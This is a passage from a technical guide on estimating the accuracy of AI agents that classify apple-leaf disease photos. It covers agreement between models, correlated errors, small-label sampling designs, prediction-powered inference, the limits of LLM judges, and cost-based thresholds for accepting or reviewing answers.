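Now suppose only half of the leaves in the group have scab and the rest have rust. The error rate rises to 0.5, but the disagreement stays at 0.32 because the classifiers have not changed their answers.

Only labels would reveal a loss of calibration. Kirsch and Gal object to this circularity, and Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about it to their final version. Kirsch and Gal also show that the equality is less surprising than it looks, because the average disagreement is the error rate predicted from the collection's own vote shares. A single model's class probabilities could be used instead. Disagreement used this way is therefore similar to average confidence and has the same weakness.

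The equality did hold under some changes in image style. Jiang and colleagues tested classifiers across photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. With pre-trained networks, it held approximately for all but three combinations of training and test images, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches, but an assessor would have needed labels to identify those three.

### Agreement-on-the-line

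Another method requires a labelled reference set instead of calibration. Across many benchmarks, plotting models' accuracy on familiar images against their accuracy on new ones gives nearly a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows the same line, and measuring agreement on the new images requires no labels.

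1. Run several models on the labelled reference set and on the unlabelled images.
2. For every pair of models, compute agreement on each set.
3. Convert the agreements with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and fit a straight line across the pairs.
4. Stop if the pairs do not lie close to the line.
5. Otherwise, apply the line's slope $s$ and intercept $t$ to each model's reference accuracy:

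$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ref}}) + t.$$

For satellite images from later years and other regions, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a model that is 80% accurate on the reference images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 75.2% on the new ones, compared with 73.8% from the line through the true accuracies.

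| New images | Fit of agreement line (R-squared) | Fit of accuracy line (R-squared) | Agreement slope | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.768 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.700 |
| Tumour tissue | 0.226 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.373 |

Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by 2 points or less on average. Step 4 makes the method attractive because the poor fit on the wildlife and tumour images is visible without labels. However, the pattern has only been observed and is not guaranteed to hold. Baek and colleagues found matching slopes for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, and most of their comparisons used more than 150 models.

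The networks in that study were trained from scratch, so they could develop different errors. Models adapted from one large pre-trained model have much less room to differ in this way. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of varying such models: starting the final layer from different random weights, shuffling the training data, and training on different subsets of it. Only the random final layers reliably made agreement follow the same line as accuracy. For versions of CLIP tested on damaged photographs, the accuracy estimates had an average percentage error of 15% with random final layers, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with subsets.

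The two poor methods failed in a dangerous direction, by overestimating accuracy on the new images. Their models kept agreeing with each other on these images, so the agreement line stayed near the diagonal, as it would if accuracy had hardly fallen.

An assessor with a few commercial agents cannot easily repeat this. They cannot randomise the final layer through a chat window or a paid interface. Rewording the prompt does not change the model's weights, so the variants may agree for the same reason that the shuffled ones did. Agents from different companies vary more, but three agents form only three pairs, which is too few to tell whether a good line is due to chance. They also may not share a line. The 2024 study cites earlier evidence that vision models trained on different image collections can have the same accuracy on familiar images but different accuracy on new ones. It found that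 language models trained on different texts did share a line, but only after fine-tuning on the same task.

Someone with six or more agents could first test the method on darkened or blurred reference leaves, as with the confidence-based estimates, and see whether the agreement line predicts the agents' true accuracies.

### How often models share errors

All of these methods depend on how different the agents' errors are, and the measurements are discouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice text questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

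Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. But accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Replacing old agents with better ones should therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the agents' answers.

Kim and colleagues also used one strong model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one supplying the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The inflation was larger for models from the same company as the one supplying the key. An assessor who treats an expensive agent's classes as labels for a cheap agent can expect the same inflation.

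Other text studies point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
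- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between small models' errors in rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 when extreme quantities counted for less. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

The two frontier models in the financial study described earlier likewise shared far more consistent errors than independence would predict.

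The most useful evidence for images comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about pictures. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the correlation between two models' correctness was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a blurred or ambiguous picture is hard for every model.

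| | VQAv2 (general) | TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | GQA (multi-step questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Majority vote of 17 models | 86.25% | 85.67% | 63.72% |
| Best available answer to each question | 95.06% | 94.18% | 83.39% |
| Effective number of independent voters | 2.86 | 3.59 | 2.49 |

The vote beat the best model only on TextVQA. Using only the best model from each family and weighting the votes by accuracy did as well as using all 17 models on GQA, almost as well on VQAv2 and slightly worse on TextVQA. Bugaud also reports that voting has 0% accuracy on a "misleading" group of questions, but this is true by definition, because the group consists of questions that the best model gets right and the vote gets wrong. The group's size is the informative number, and it ranges from 1.5% to 6.5% of all questions.

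A formula from survey sampling, which Bugaud uses to explain the result, shows how little a small panel gains. If $n$ voters have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. Three models from one family, at a correlation of 0.67, are worth 1.3. Three from different families, at 0.53, are worth 1.5. With a correlation of 0.53 even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two. (The table uses a different measure, which gives higher values.)

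Zhang gives examples in which three separately trained vision-language models chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, and their output barely changed when he blurred the relevant part of the picture. The two agents in the apple-leaf study also seem to have shared a few confident errors. None of these studies measured how often the newest commercial agents make the same errors on photographs of leaves, so an assessor should treat the correlations above as starting assumptions and replace them with measurements.

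### Testing whether a claimed accuracy is possible

Disagreement between agents can disprove a claim about their accuracy, whether or not their errors are independent. Suppose a supplier says that two agents are each at least 90% accurate on both scab and healthy leaves. The assessor runs them on the same 100 leaves. Agent A labels 80 as scab, and agent B labels 40 as scab.

Let $Q$ be the unknown number of leaves with scab, and let $x$ be an accuracy that both agents reach on both classes. B gave only 40 scab answers, so it identified at most 40 scabbed leaves correctly, and $xQ \leq 40$. A gave only 20 healthy answers, so $x(100 - Q) \leq 20$. Adding the two inequalities gives $100x \leq 60$, so the two agents cannot both exceed 60% on both classes, however many leaves have scab. The supplier's claim is therefore false for at least one of them.

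Corrada-Emmanuel generalises this to any number of classes by checking whether the claim could hold under each possible set of class totals. In one example, a panel of people and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the better reply or declaring a tie. The correct verdicts have 351 possible sets of totals, and none of them allows both graders to be more than 46% accurate on all three verdicts. GPT-4 was well below that limit on ties, getting only about 14% of them right according to a vote of human experts.

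The method began with two-class tasks, in work such as *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024). The method cannot confirm a claim. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) distinguishes consistency, which can be checked from the answers alone, from soundness, which requires the answer key.

Asking opposite questions can reveal errors that two agents share, as well as errors made by one. If both agents say that a leaf has scab and, in a separate prompt, that it is free of scab, they have made the same mistake on that leaf. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, count such cases to get a lower limit on shared error, and prove that this lower limit can't be raised without further assumptions.

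They tested 15 open models on text claims. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. Most of the other shared errors produced no contradiction, as when both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. For an agent that never contradicts itself, this lower limit on errors would be zero however often it was wrong.

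### Choosing agents whose errors are less likely to coincide

Diversity is easy to overvalue. If two agents have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the share of leaves that both get wrong is

$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

Gorbett and colleagues use this identity to explain a disappointing result. They trained small classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. We can put their correlations into the formula to estimate what an assessor might gain on 4,000 leaves.

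| Pair of agents | Error rate of each | Error correlation | Leaves that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 0 | 160 |
| Different families | 20% | 0.26 | 326 |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 390 |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 274 |

The more accurate pair does better than the more varied one. An assessor should therefore drop weak agents first and then look for variety among the rest.

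Among agents of similar accuracy, one from each family is a reasonable default, since extra members of a family add cost but little information. Brand names don't reliably show which agents belong to the same family. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. It helps to ask a supplier which model a product is built on. Very high agreement on difficult images, where good agents should differ, is another reason to suspect a common origin.

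Choosing models by how different they seem has so far helped only a little in avoiding shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used one measure of diversity to select the 200 most diverse groups of language models and compared them with groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, by 0.014 on a chance-corrected scale (interval −0.029 to +0.002).

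The direct approach is to measure shared errors on the reference set. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses labels to score groups of vision-language models by how far their failures coincide, taking each model in turn as the point of comparison. For two agents, it is enough to measure the share of the better agent's errors on which the other agent gives a different class. Suppose the better agent misclassifies 60 of 500 reference leaves and the second agent disagrees on 24 of those 60. Comparing their answers would expose 40% of the better agent's errors, close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for their pairs, and miss the other 36, where both agents give the same wrong class.

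The agents also have to answer separately. If one sees another's answer, or both see the same search result, their agreement partly reflects what they were shown. The log should keep each agent's first answer before any exchange, and the assessor should compute agreement from those answers alone.

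## Checking the profile with a small number of labels

The agent's log has no labels to check its answers against, but a pathologist can provide them for a random sample of the leaf images in the folder. The assessor can then estimate the agent's accuracy without assuming anything about how the folder differs from a reference set, because the sample comes from the folder itself. The estimate still varies by chance, but the assessor can work out roughly how much before paying for any labels.

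### What 25, 100 or 400 labels show

If the agent is right on a share $\hat{a}$ of $n$ randomly chosen leaves, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n}}.$$

| Labels | Margin at 80% accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 76% to 84% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The margin hardly depends on the size of the folder, so 100 labels give almost the same margin for 400,000 leaf images as for 4,000.

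The formula is rough for small samples, where the Wilson interval is more accurate. When 20 of 25 answers are right, the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91%. Small numbers also limit what the assessor can learn about any one disease. If only eight of the 100 labelled leaves have black rot and the agent gets six of them right, its accuracy on black rot could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 93%.

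When the sample contains no errors, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. An agent with an error rate of $e$ gets all $n$ sampled leaves right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is 4.6% for an error rate of 5% and 60 leaves. Sixty right answers in a row therefore rule out error rates much above 5%, but an error rate of 5% would still mean 200 wrong classes among 4,000 leaves. The upper limit on the error rate is approximately $3/n$, so it takes about 300 labels without an error to show that the rate is below 1%.

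### Drawing the sample and hiding the agent's answers

These calculations require every leaf in the folder to have the same chance of selection. The first 100 files might all come from one orchard, and a pathologist who chose the leaves would probably favour clear photographs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of comparing a model's ratings with experts' on a convenience sample, finding good agreement, and then dropping the experts. Kim adds that such studies rarely justify their sample sizes.

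A program should select the leaves, and the pathologist should label all of them, because replacing a blurred photograph with a sharper one would make the agent look better than it is. If the pathologist can't decide on a label, they should record that. The assessor can then compute accuracy twice, counting the agent's answers on those leaves first as right and then as wrong.

The pathologist should also label the images without seeing the agent's class, confidence or reason. If the agent is 80% accurate and a pathologist who sees its answers accepts a quarter of its mistakes, its measured accuracy will be about 85%. More labels won't fix this, because they only narrow the margin of error around 85%.

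### Sampling by group

The log can help decide how to spread the labels. The assessor divides the folder into groups by confidence and consistency, draws a random sample within each, and weights each group's result by its share of the folder. With $N_h$ leaves in group $h$, $N$ in total, and a sample error rate of $\hat{e}_h$, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{e}_h.$$

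Suppose the cooperative's next folder has 5,000 leaf images. The pathologist labels 50 from each of four groups, and for simplicity, each sample's error rate equals its group's true error rate.

| Group | Leaves | Errors in the group (unknown to the assessor) | Labels | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 4,000 | 400 | 50 | 5 |
| Consistent but not confident | 400 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
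| Confident but not consistent | 400 | 120 | 50 | 15 |
| Neither | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The pathologist finds 55 errors among 200 leaves, or 27.5%, but that figure gives the small groups far too much weight. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the 5,000 leaves gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.08 × 30% + 0.04 × 50% = 14%, which is the true rate of 700 errors in 5,000.

Equal numbers per group are a poor use of the labels, though. The variance of the estimate is

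$$\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{e_h(1-e_h)}{n_h},$$

where $e_h$ is the group's true error rate and $n_h$ is its number of labels. The largest group dominates this sum unless it gets plenty of labels.

| Division of 200 labels | Labels in the confident and consistent group | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50 | ±6.8 points |
| Simple random sample, no groups | about 160 | ±4.8 points |
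| In proportion to group size | 160 | ±4.6 points |
| Best possible, given the true error rates | 146 | ±4.6 points |

Even the best division puts nearly three quarters of the labels in the group that looks safest. It also barely improves on proportional sampling, which doesn't require the assessor to guess any error rates.

Gains from grouping vary widely. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated the zero-shot accuracy of a CLIP model on many image datasets, using ten groups based on predicted correctness, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. Compared with a simple random sample, grouping did not reduce the number of labels needed on a dataset of game-like scenes, but reduced it to about a fifth on photographs of cars and about a tenth on CIFAR-10. A reduction to a tenth is possible only if the groups account for about 90%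 of the variation in correctness. The largest reductions came when a more accurate CLIP model supplied the predictions of correctness. In the apple-leaf study, GPT-4o's stated confidence was associated with only 13% of the variation, so an assessor with a similar agent should expect a much smaller reduction.

Unequal sampling can make estimates worse when it relies on the agent's confidence. Fogliato and colleagues also tried giving more labels to groups whose confidence scores implied more varied outcomes, and on some tasks the estimates were worse than those from a simple random sample. On one dataset, the rule gave too few labels to the most confident group, where the model was right on some images and wrong on others. The researchers advise particular caution when the new images differ from the familiar ones.

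Later work on language models supports the simpler method. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used existing human judgements to simulate collecting labels. They too found that unequal sampling can increase error when outcomes vary among items with confident scores. They recommend starting by sampling each score group in proportion to its size. Using an initial batch of labels to decide where to put the rest lowered the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but for only one of eight configurations on human-preference data. It also made the uncertainty harder to state. On the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals that pooled both batches contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

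Kim's calculations suggest that varying the sampling rate between groups brings only a modest gain anyway. It saves at most 12.9% of the expert ratings when the model's ratings predict experts' ratings very well in one group and poorly in another, and about 2% when the difference between the groups is smaller.

### Why labelling only doubtful leaves misses most errors

A pathologist who skips the leaves on which the agent is confident and consistent will miss any errors among them. Suppose the pathologist labels all 1,000 leaves in the other three groups, five times as many as before, and finds 300 errors. An assessor who assumed that the remaining answers were right would put the agent's accuracy at 94%, when it is 86%. Correcting the 300 errors would leave the folder 92% correct, with 400 of the unchecked leaves still misclassified.

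Those 1,000 labels would still be useful for correcting classes, but they can't show how accurate the agent is on the other 4,000 leaves. An assessor who wants to do both needs some labels for each, and should draw the random sample first.

Zhang and colleagues give similar advice after finding that most errors in their financial study passed a consistency filter. They recommend labelling a small sample before trusting such a filter in a new field, and reporting both the error rate among accepted answers and the share of all errors that the filter accepts. If a filter accepted only confident and consistent answers for the 5,000 leaves, 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong, and these would make up 57% of all errors. The 10% alone might look tolerable to someone who didn't know how many leaves it covered.

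### Prediction-powered estimation

The assessor can also use the log after the labels arrive. Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a proxy that is available for every image with labels for a few. Here the proxy for a right answer is the agent's confidence $c_i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is the mean proxy over all $N$ images plus the mean correction on the $n$ labelled ones:

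$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} (r_i - c_i).$$

Suppose the agent's mean confidence is 0.88 over 4,000 leaves. On 100 randomly chosen leaves, its mean confidence is 0.89, but only 63 answers are right. The correction is 0.63 − 0.89 = −0.26, so the estimated accuracy is 0.88 − 0.26 = 0.62, or 62%. The agent's overconfidence cancels out, and the estimate is one point below the sample's 63% accuracy because the agent was slightly more confident on the sampled leaves than on the full set.

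The adjustment may be too large or too small, so later versions multiply it by a weight $w$:

$$\hat{a}_w = \bar{r}_{\text{labelled}} + w\,(\bar{c}_{\text{all}} - \bar{c}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the confidence scores, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data, because the original method can do worse than using the labels alone when the confidence scores are a poor proxy for correctness. The best weight is the covariance between confidence and correctness divided by the variance of confidence, and it can fall outside the range 0 to 1. GPT-4o's confidences in the apple-leaf study varied so little that its best weight would be about 4.3, and using it would change the estimate in the example from 62% to 58.7%.

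### How many labels a confidence signal is worth

With many unlabelled images and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$(1-\rho^2) \times \text{the variance from the labels alone},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and correctness. This puts a confidence signal on a scale that an assessor can price, since $n$ labels with the proxy are worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$ without it. The table applies the formula to the two correlations from the apple-leaf profile, and to consistency in the financial study, for which the published counts give a correlation of 0.30.

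| Proxy | Correlation with correctness | 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.126 | 102 |
| Consistency, financial questions | 0.30 | 110 |
| GPT-4o's stated confidence | 0.361 | 115 |
| A proxy strong enough to halve the labelling | 0.707 | 200 |

For someone who already has 100 labels, four thousand confidence scores from Qwen therefore help about as much as two more labels would. GPT-4o's scores would narrow the margin of error from 7.8 points to 7.3, a reduction in variance of about 13%. With the weight left at 1, the reduction would be only about 5%.

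Running the agent on more images helps very little when the correlation $\rho$ is weak. Kim calculates that if a model's ratings explain 10% of the variation in experts' ratings, doubling the number of model-rated items from 200 to 400 reduces the number of expert ratings needed from 95 to 92. If they explain 80%, the same doubling reduces it from 33 to 25. The number of expert ratings needed can't fall below $(1-\rho^2)$ times the number needed without the model, however many items the model rates.

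Better proxies reduce the number of labels needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested how many labelled images it took to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 with predictions from a computer-vision model and 449 without. For detecting deforestation in the Amazon, they needed 21 labels with predictions and 35 without. Those models predicted the feature that the researchers wanted to count, which is easier than predicting when a general-purpose agent is wrong. In both cases, treating the predictions as labels gave an interval that missed the true value.

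*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found the same danger in machine translation. When translation systems were compared using only one language model's scores, the intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of 95%. Adding human scores raised this to about 95%, with narrower intervals than human scores alone gave. Gao and colleagues also warn that significance tests based on an estimated weight can be overconfident when labels are few.

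An assessor who has already sampled by group gains little by adding the correction, because both methods use the same information. Liu and colleagues labelled a quarter of the items in each dataset, sampled from ten score groups, and found that the best fixed correction cut the mean squared error by only a further 1.0% to 5.3%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods by fitting a separate weight in each group, which helps most when the proxy is much better in some groups than in others. Several weights are hard to fit well with only 100 labels, so for most assessors a proportional sample and a weighted average are enough.

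### Can another model supply the labels?

A stronger agent could label all 4,000 leaves for a few dollars, and the assessor could use a small number of expert labels to correct for its mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can reduce the need for expert labels. They considered a judge model that marks each answer right or wrong, with expert marks for a random subset. No unbiased method of combining the two can reduce the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. If the judge's marks are right no more often than the agent's answers, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

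For an example below that limit, suppose a two-class task where the agent and the judge are each right on 90% of leaves, with independent errors. The judge disagrees with the agent on 18% of leaves and is wrong on half of those. The squared correlation is 0.39, so 100 expert labels are worth 164. If the two models instead share half of their errors, the 100 labels are worth only 125. Models often share errors, as the previous section described, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

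Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings in labels on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When the judge marked answers only as right or wrong, every saving was below a factor of two, and many were well below it, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its marks increased the savings somewhat, but they stayed below a factor of two for models about as strong as the judge.

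High agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge is useful. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time but saves no labels. The same limits apply to human judges, such as the poorly instructed crowdworkers Dorner and colleagues mention. A cooperative that asked its growers to label leaves because they are cheaper than a pathologist would still need expert labels to correct the growers' mistakes.

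A judge may still help somewhat if it is much better than the agent, or if checking an answer is easier than producing one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge can beat expert labels alone under some conditions. The advantage is largest when the true accuracy is near 50%, but an agent being considered for deployment should be well above that.

The correction for one agent may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. For biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a $J$ of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, reusing a judge's error rates across two models made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. The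 assessor therefore needs expert labels for each agent's answers, which removes much of the saving.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when an LLM judge compares two texts, the comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of a text from the judge's preference for how it is presented. The paper proposes using a few trusted labels as a test.

### When the labels contain mistakes

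Pathologists make mistakes too, especially from photographs. Suppose that a pathologist's label confirms 95% of the agent's right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones. Fiedler gives the formula for the accuracy that an imperfect judge will report, and it works equally well for a person. With $a$ for true accuracy, $q_1$ for the share of right answers confirmed and $q_0$ for the share of wrong answers rejected,

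$$\text{measured accuracy} = a\,q_1 + (1-a)(1-q_0).$$

Label mistakes matter most when the agent is very good. They will make an agent that is 98% accurate score 93.3%, so its error rate will look more than three times as high as it is. An agent that is 80% accurate will score 78%, a difference that hardly matters with 100 labels.

Given estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$, the assessor can reverse the formula:

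$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The denominator is Youden's $J$. When it is small, slight errors in $q_1$ and $q_0$ produce large errors in the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly estimates the error rates of model judges on a small labelled set and allows for them when testing a model.

A second pathologist could independently label 30 of the 100 leaves, and a laboratory could settle the disagreements. To catch mistakes that both pathologists make, the laboratory would also have to test some leaves they agree on.

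### Whether 100 labels are worth the cost

The cooperative turned to an agent because expert labels are expensive. Whether a small number of them are worth buying depends on what a wrong decision would cost. Suppose a pathologist labels 12 leaves an hour and charges $100 an hour, so 100 labels cost about $830. The cooperative believes the agent is 95% accurate, but it may be only 80% accurate. On 4,000 leaves, that would mean 800 wrong classes instead of 200. If each wrong class costs $10 in wasted spray or untreated disease, accepting the weaker agent by mistake would cost an extra $6,000.

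A sample of 100 would almost always reveal the difference. An agent with 80% accuracy has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 90 right, while an agent with 95% accuracy has about a 99% chance. The labels are therefore worth buying if the assessor thinks there is more than about a 14% chance ($830 out of $6,000) that the agent is the weaker one. GPT-4o was 58% accurate in the apple-leaf profile, so a 14% chance is not a pessimistic guess for an untested agent.

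Buying only 25 labels would cut the cost to about $210, but would make it harder to tell an agent that is 80% accurate from one that is 95% accurate. If the assessor accepted the agent only when at least 24 of the 25 answers were right, the 80% agent would pass about 3% of the time, but the 95% agent would fail about 36% of the time. That failure rate might be acceptable if rejecting a good agent only meant trying another one.

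The objection is stronger when errors are cheap or labels are expensive. If each wrong class cost $1, the possible loss would be $600, less than the price of 100 labels. If each label needed a $50 laboratory test, 100 labels would cost $5,000, and for a single folder they would be worth buying only if the cooperative were already nearly certain that the agent was bad. Across twenty similar folders the possible loss would be $120,000, and even laboratory labels would be cheap by comparison, provided that the assessor kept labelling a few leaves from each new folder to check that it resembled the earlier ones.

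## Turning the profile into a decision to accept, review or refuse

With a profile and some labels, the assessor can decide whether to use the agent at all, how much weight to give it against other agents, and whether to accept its answer on a particular leaf. An agent-level average, such as an accuracy of 86%, helps with the first two decisions but not the third, because it gives the agent's answer on every leaf in the folder the same 86% chance of being right.

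Suppose several agents vote on which of two equally common classes a leaf belongs to, and their errors are independent. The best weight for the vote of an agent with accuracy $p$ is then $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better agent outvotes two of the weaker ones. If the weaker agents share errors, their joint vote should get even less weight.

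### The acceptance rule

Suppose that checking a leaf costs $c$ and that a wrong class costs $L$ if nobody catches it. If the agent's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-q)L$ on average. Checking it costs $c$ whether the agent was right or wrong. Accepting is therefore cheaper when $(1-q)L < c$, or

$$q > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a review costs \$1 and an error costs \$10, the threshold is 90%. Accepting an answer with a 95% chance of being right costs 50 cents on average, and accepting one with a 70% chance costs \$3.

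*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits this cost-based approach to a 1970 paper by Chow. For agents built on language models, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The pathologist in the previous section charged about \$8.30 per leaf. If an error costs \$10, that would put the threshold at 0.17, so paying the pathologist to check an individual leaf would make sense only when the agent's answer had less than a 17% chance of being right. The pathologist's 100 labels were still worth buying because they informed a decision about 4,000 leaves. For routine checks, the cooperative needs someone cheaper, such as a trained orchard worker who charges \$1 per leaf.

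The worker will also make mistakes. If a share $r$ of the checked leaves still end up with the wrong class, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that the threshold falls to

$$1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

A worker who gets 5% of the checked leaves wrong lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85. The assessor should measure $r$ on the kinds of leaves that go to review, which are probably harder than average.

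Some errors also cost more than others. Suppose that calling a diseased leaf healthy costs \$20, while calling a healthy leaf diseased wastes \$2 of spray. If a review costs \$1 and is always right, the threshold is 0.95 for "healthy" answers and 0.50 for answers that name a disease. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also points out that a single threshold for all classes cannot account for this difference.

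### Measured accuracy in place of stated confidence

Suppose the agent states a confidence of 0.95 for all 4,000 leaves but is right on only 70% of them. An assessor who uses 0.95 as $q$ will accept every answer and expect the errors to cost \$2,000. They will cost \$12,000, three times the \$4,000 that a perfect reviewer would have charged to check every leaf.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it is enough to know which side of the threshold a probability is on, without knowing its exact value. The assessor can often find this out for each leaf, or group of similar answers, from a random sample of labels.

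The table applies the rule to the folder of 5,000 leaves from the previous section. Each review has an expected cost of \$1.50, which is the worker's \$1 fee plus \$0.50 for the 5% chance of a \$10 mistake.

| Group | Leaves | Accuracy | Saving per review | Saving for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither confident nor consistent | 200 | 50% | \$3.50 | \$700 |
| Confident but not consistent | 400 | 70% | \$1.50 | \$600 |
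| Consistent but not confident | 400 | 80% | \$0.50 | \$200 |
| Confident and consistent | 4,000 | 90% | −\$0.50 | −\$2,000 |

Accepting every answer would cost \$7,000, and checking every leaf would cost \$7,500, so the agent's average accuracy of 86% is just enough to justify using it. Checking only the first three groups would cost \$5,500. If the worker had time to check only 200 leaves, all 200 should come from the first group, where each check saves the most. If the agent had been less than 85% accurate on every group, every leaf would have needed checking, and the assessor should have refused the agent.

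The 200 labels used to estimate these accuracies would cost about \$1,700 at the pathologist's rate, slightly more than the \$1,500 saved by sorting the leaves. For one folder, the main reason to buy them is the risk that the agent is much worse than expected. They are better value if the cooperative can use the same groups for later folders.

### Error rate against share accepted

Errors and reviews can be hard to weigh on the same scale, for example when the error is a missed outbreak. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* instead describes setting a maximum error rate for accepted answers and choosing the threshold to meet it.

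The assessor can find that threshold by ranking the answers from most to least trusted and plotting the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) calls these two quantities selective risk and coverage, and uses the area under the curve to summarise it. The 5,000 leaves give four points on the curve.

| Groups accepted | Share of leaves accepted | Error rate among accepted | Share of all errors accepted |
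|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 80% | 10.0% | 57% |
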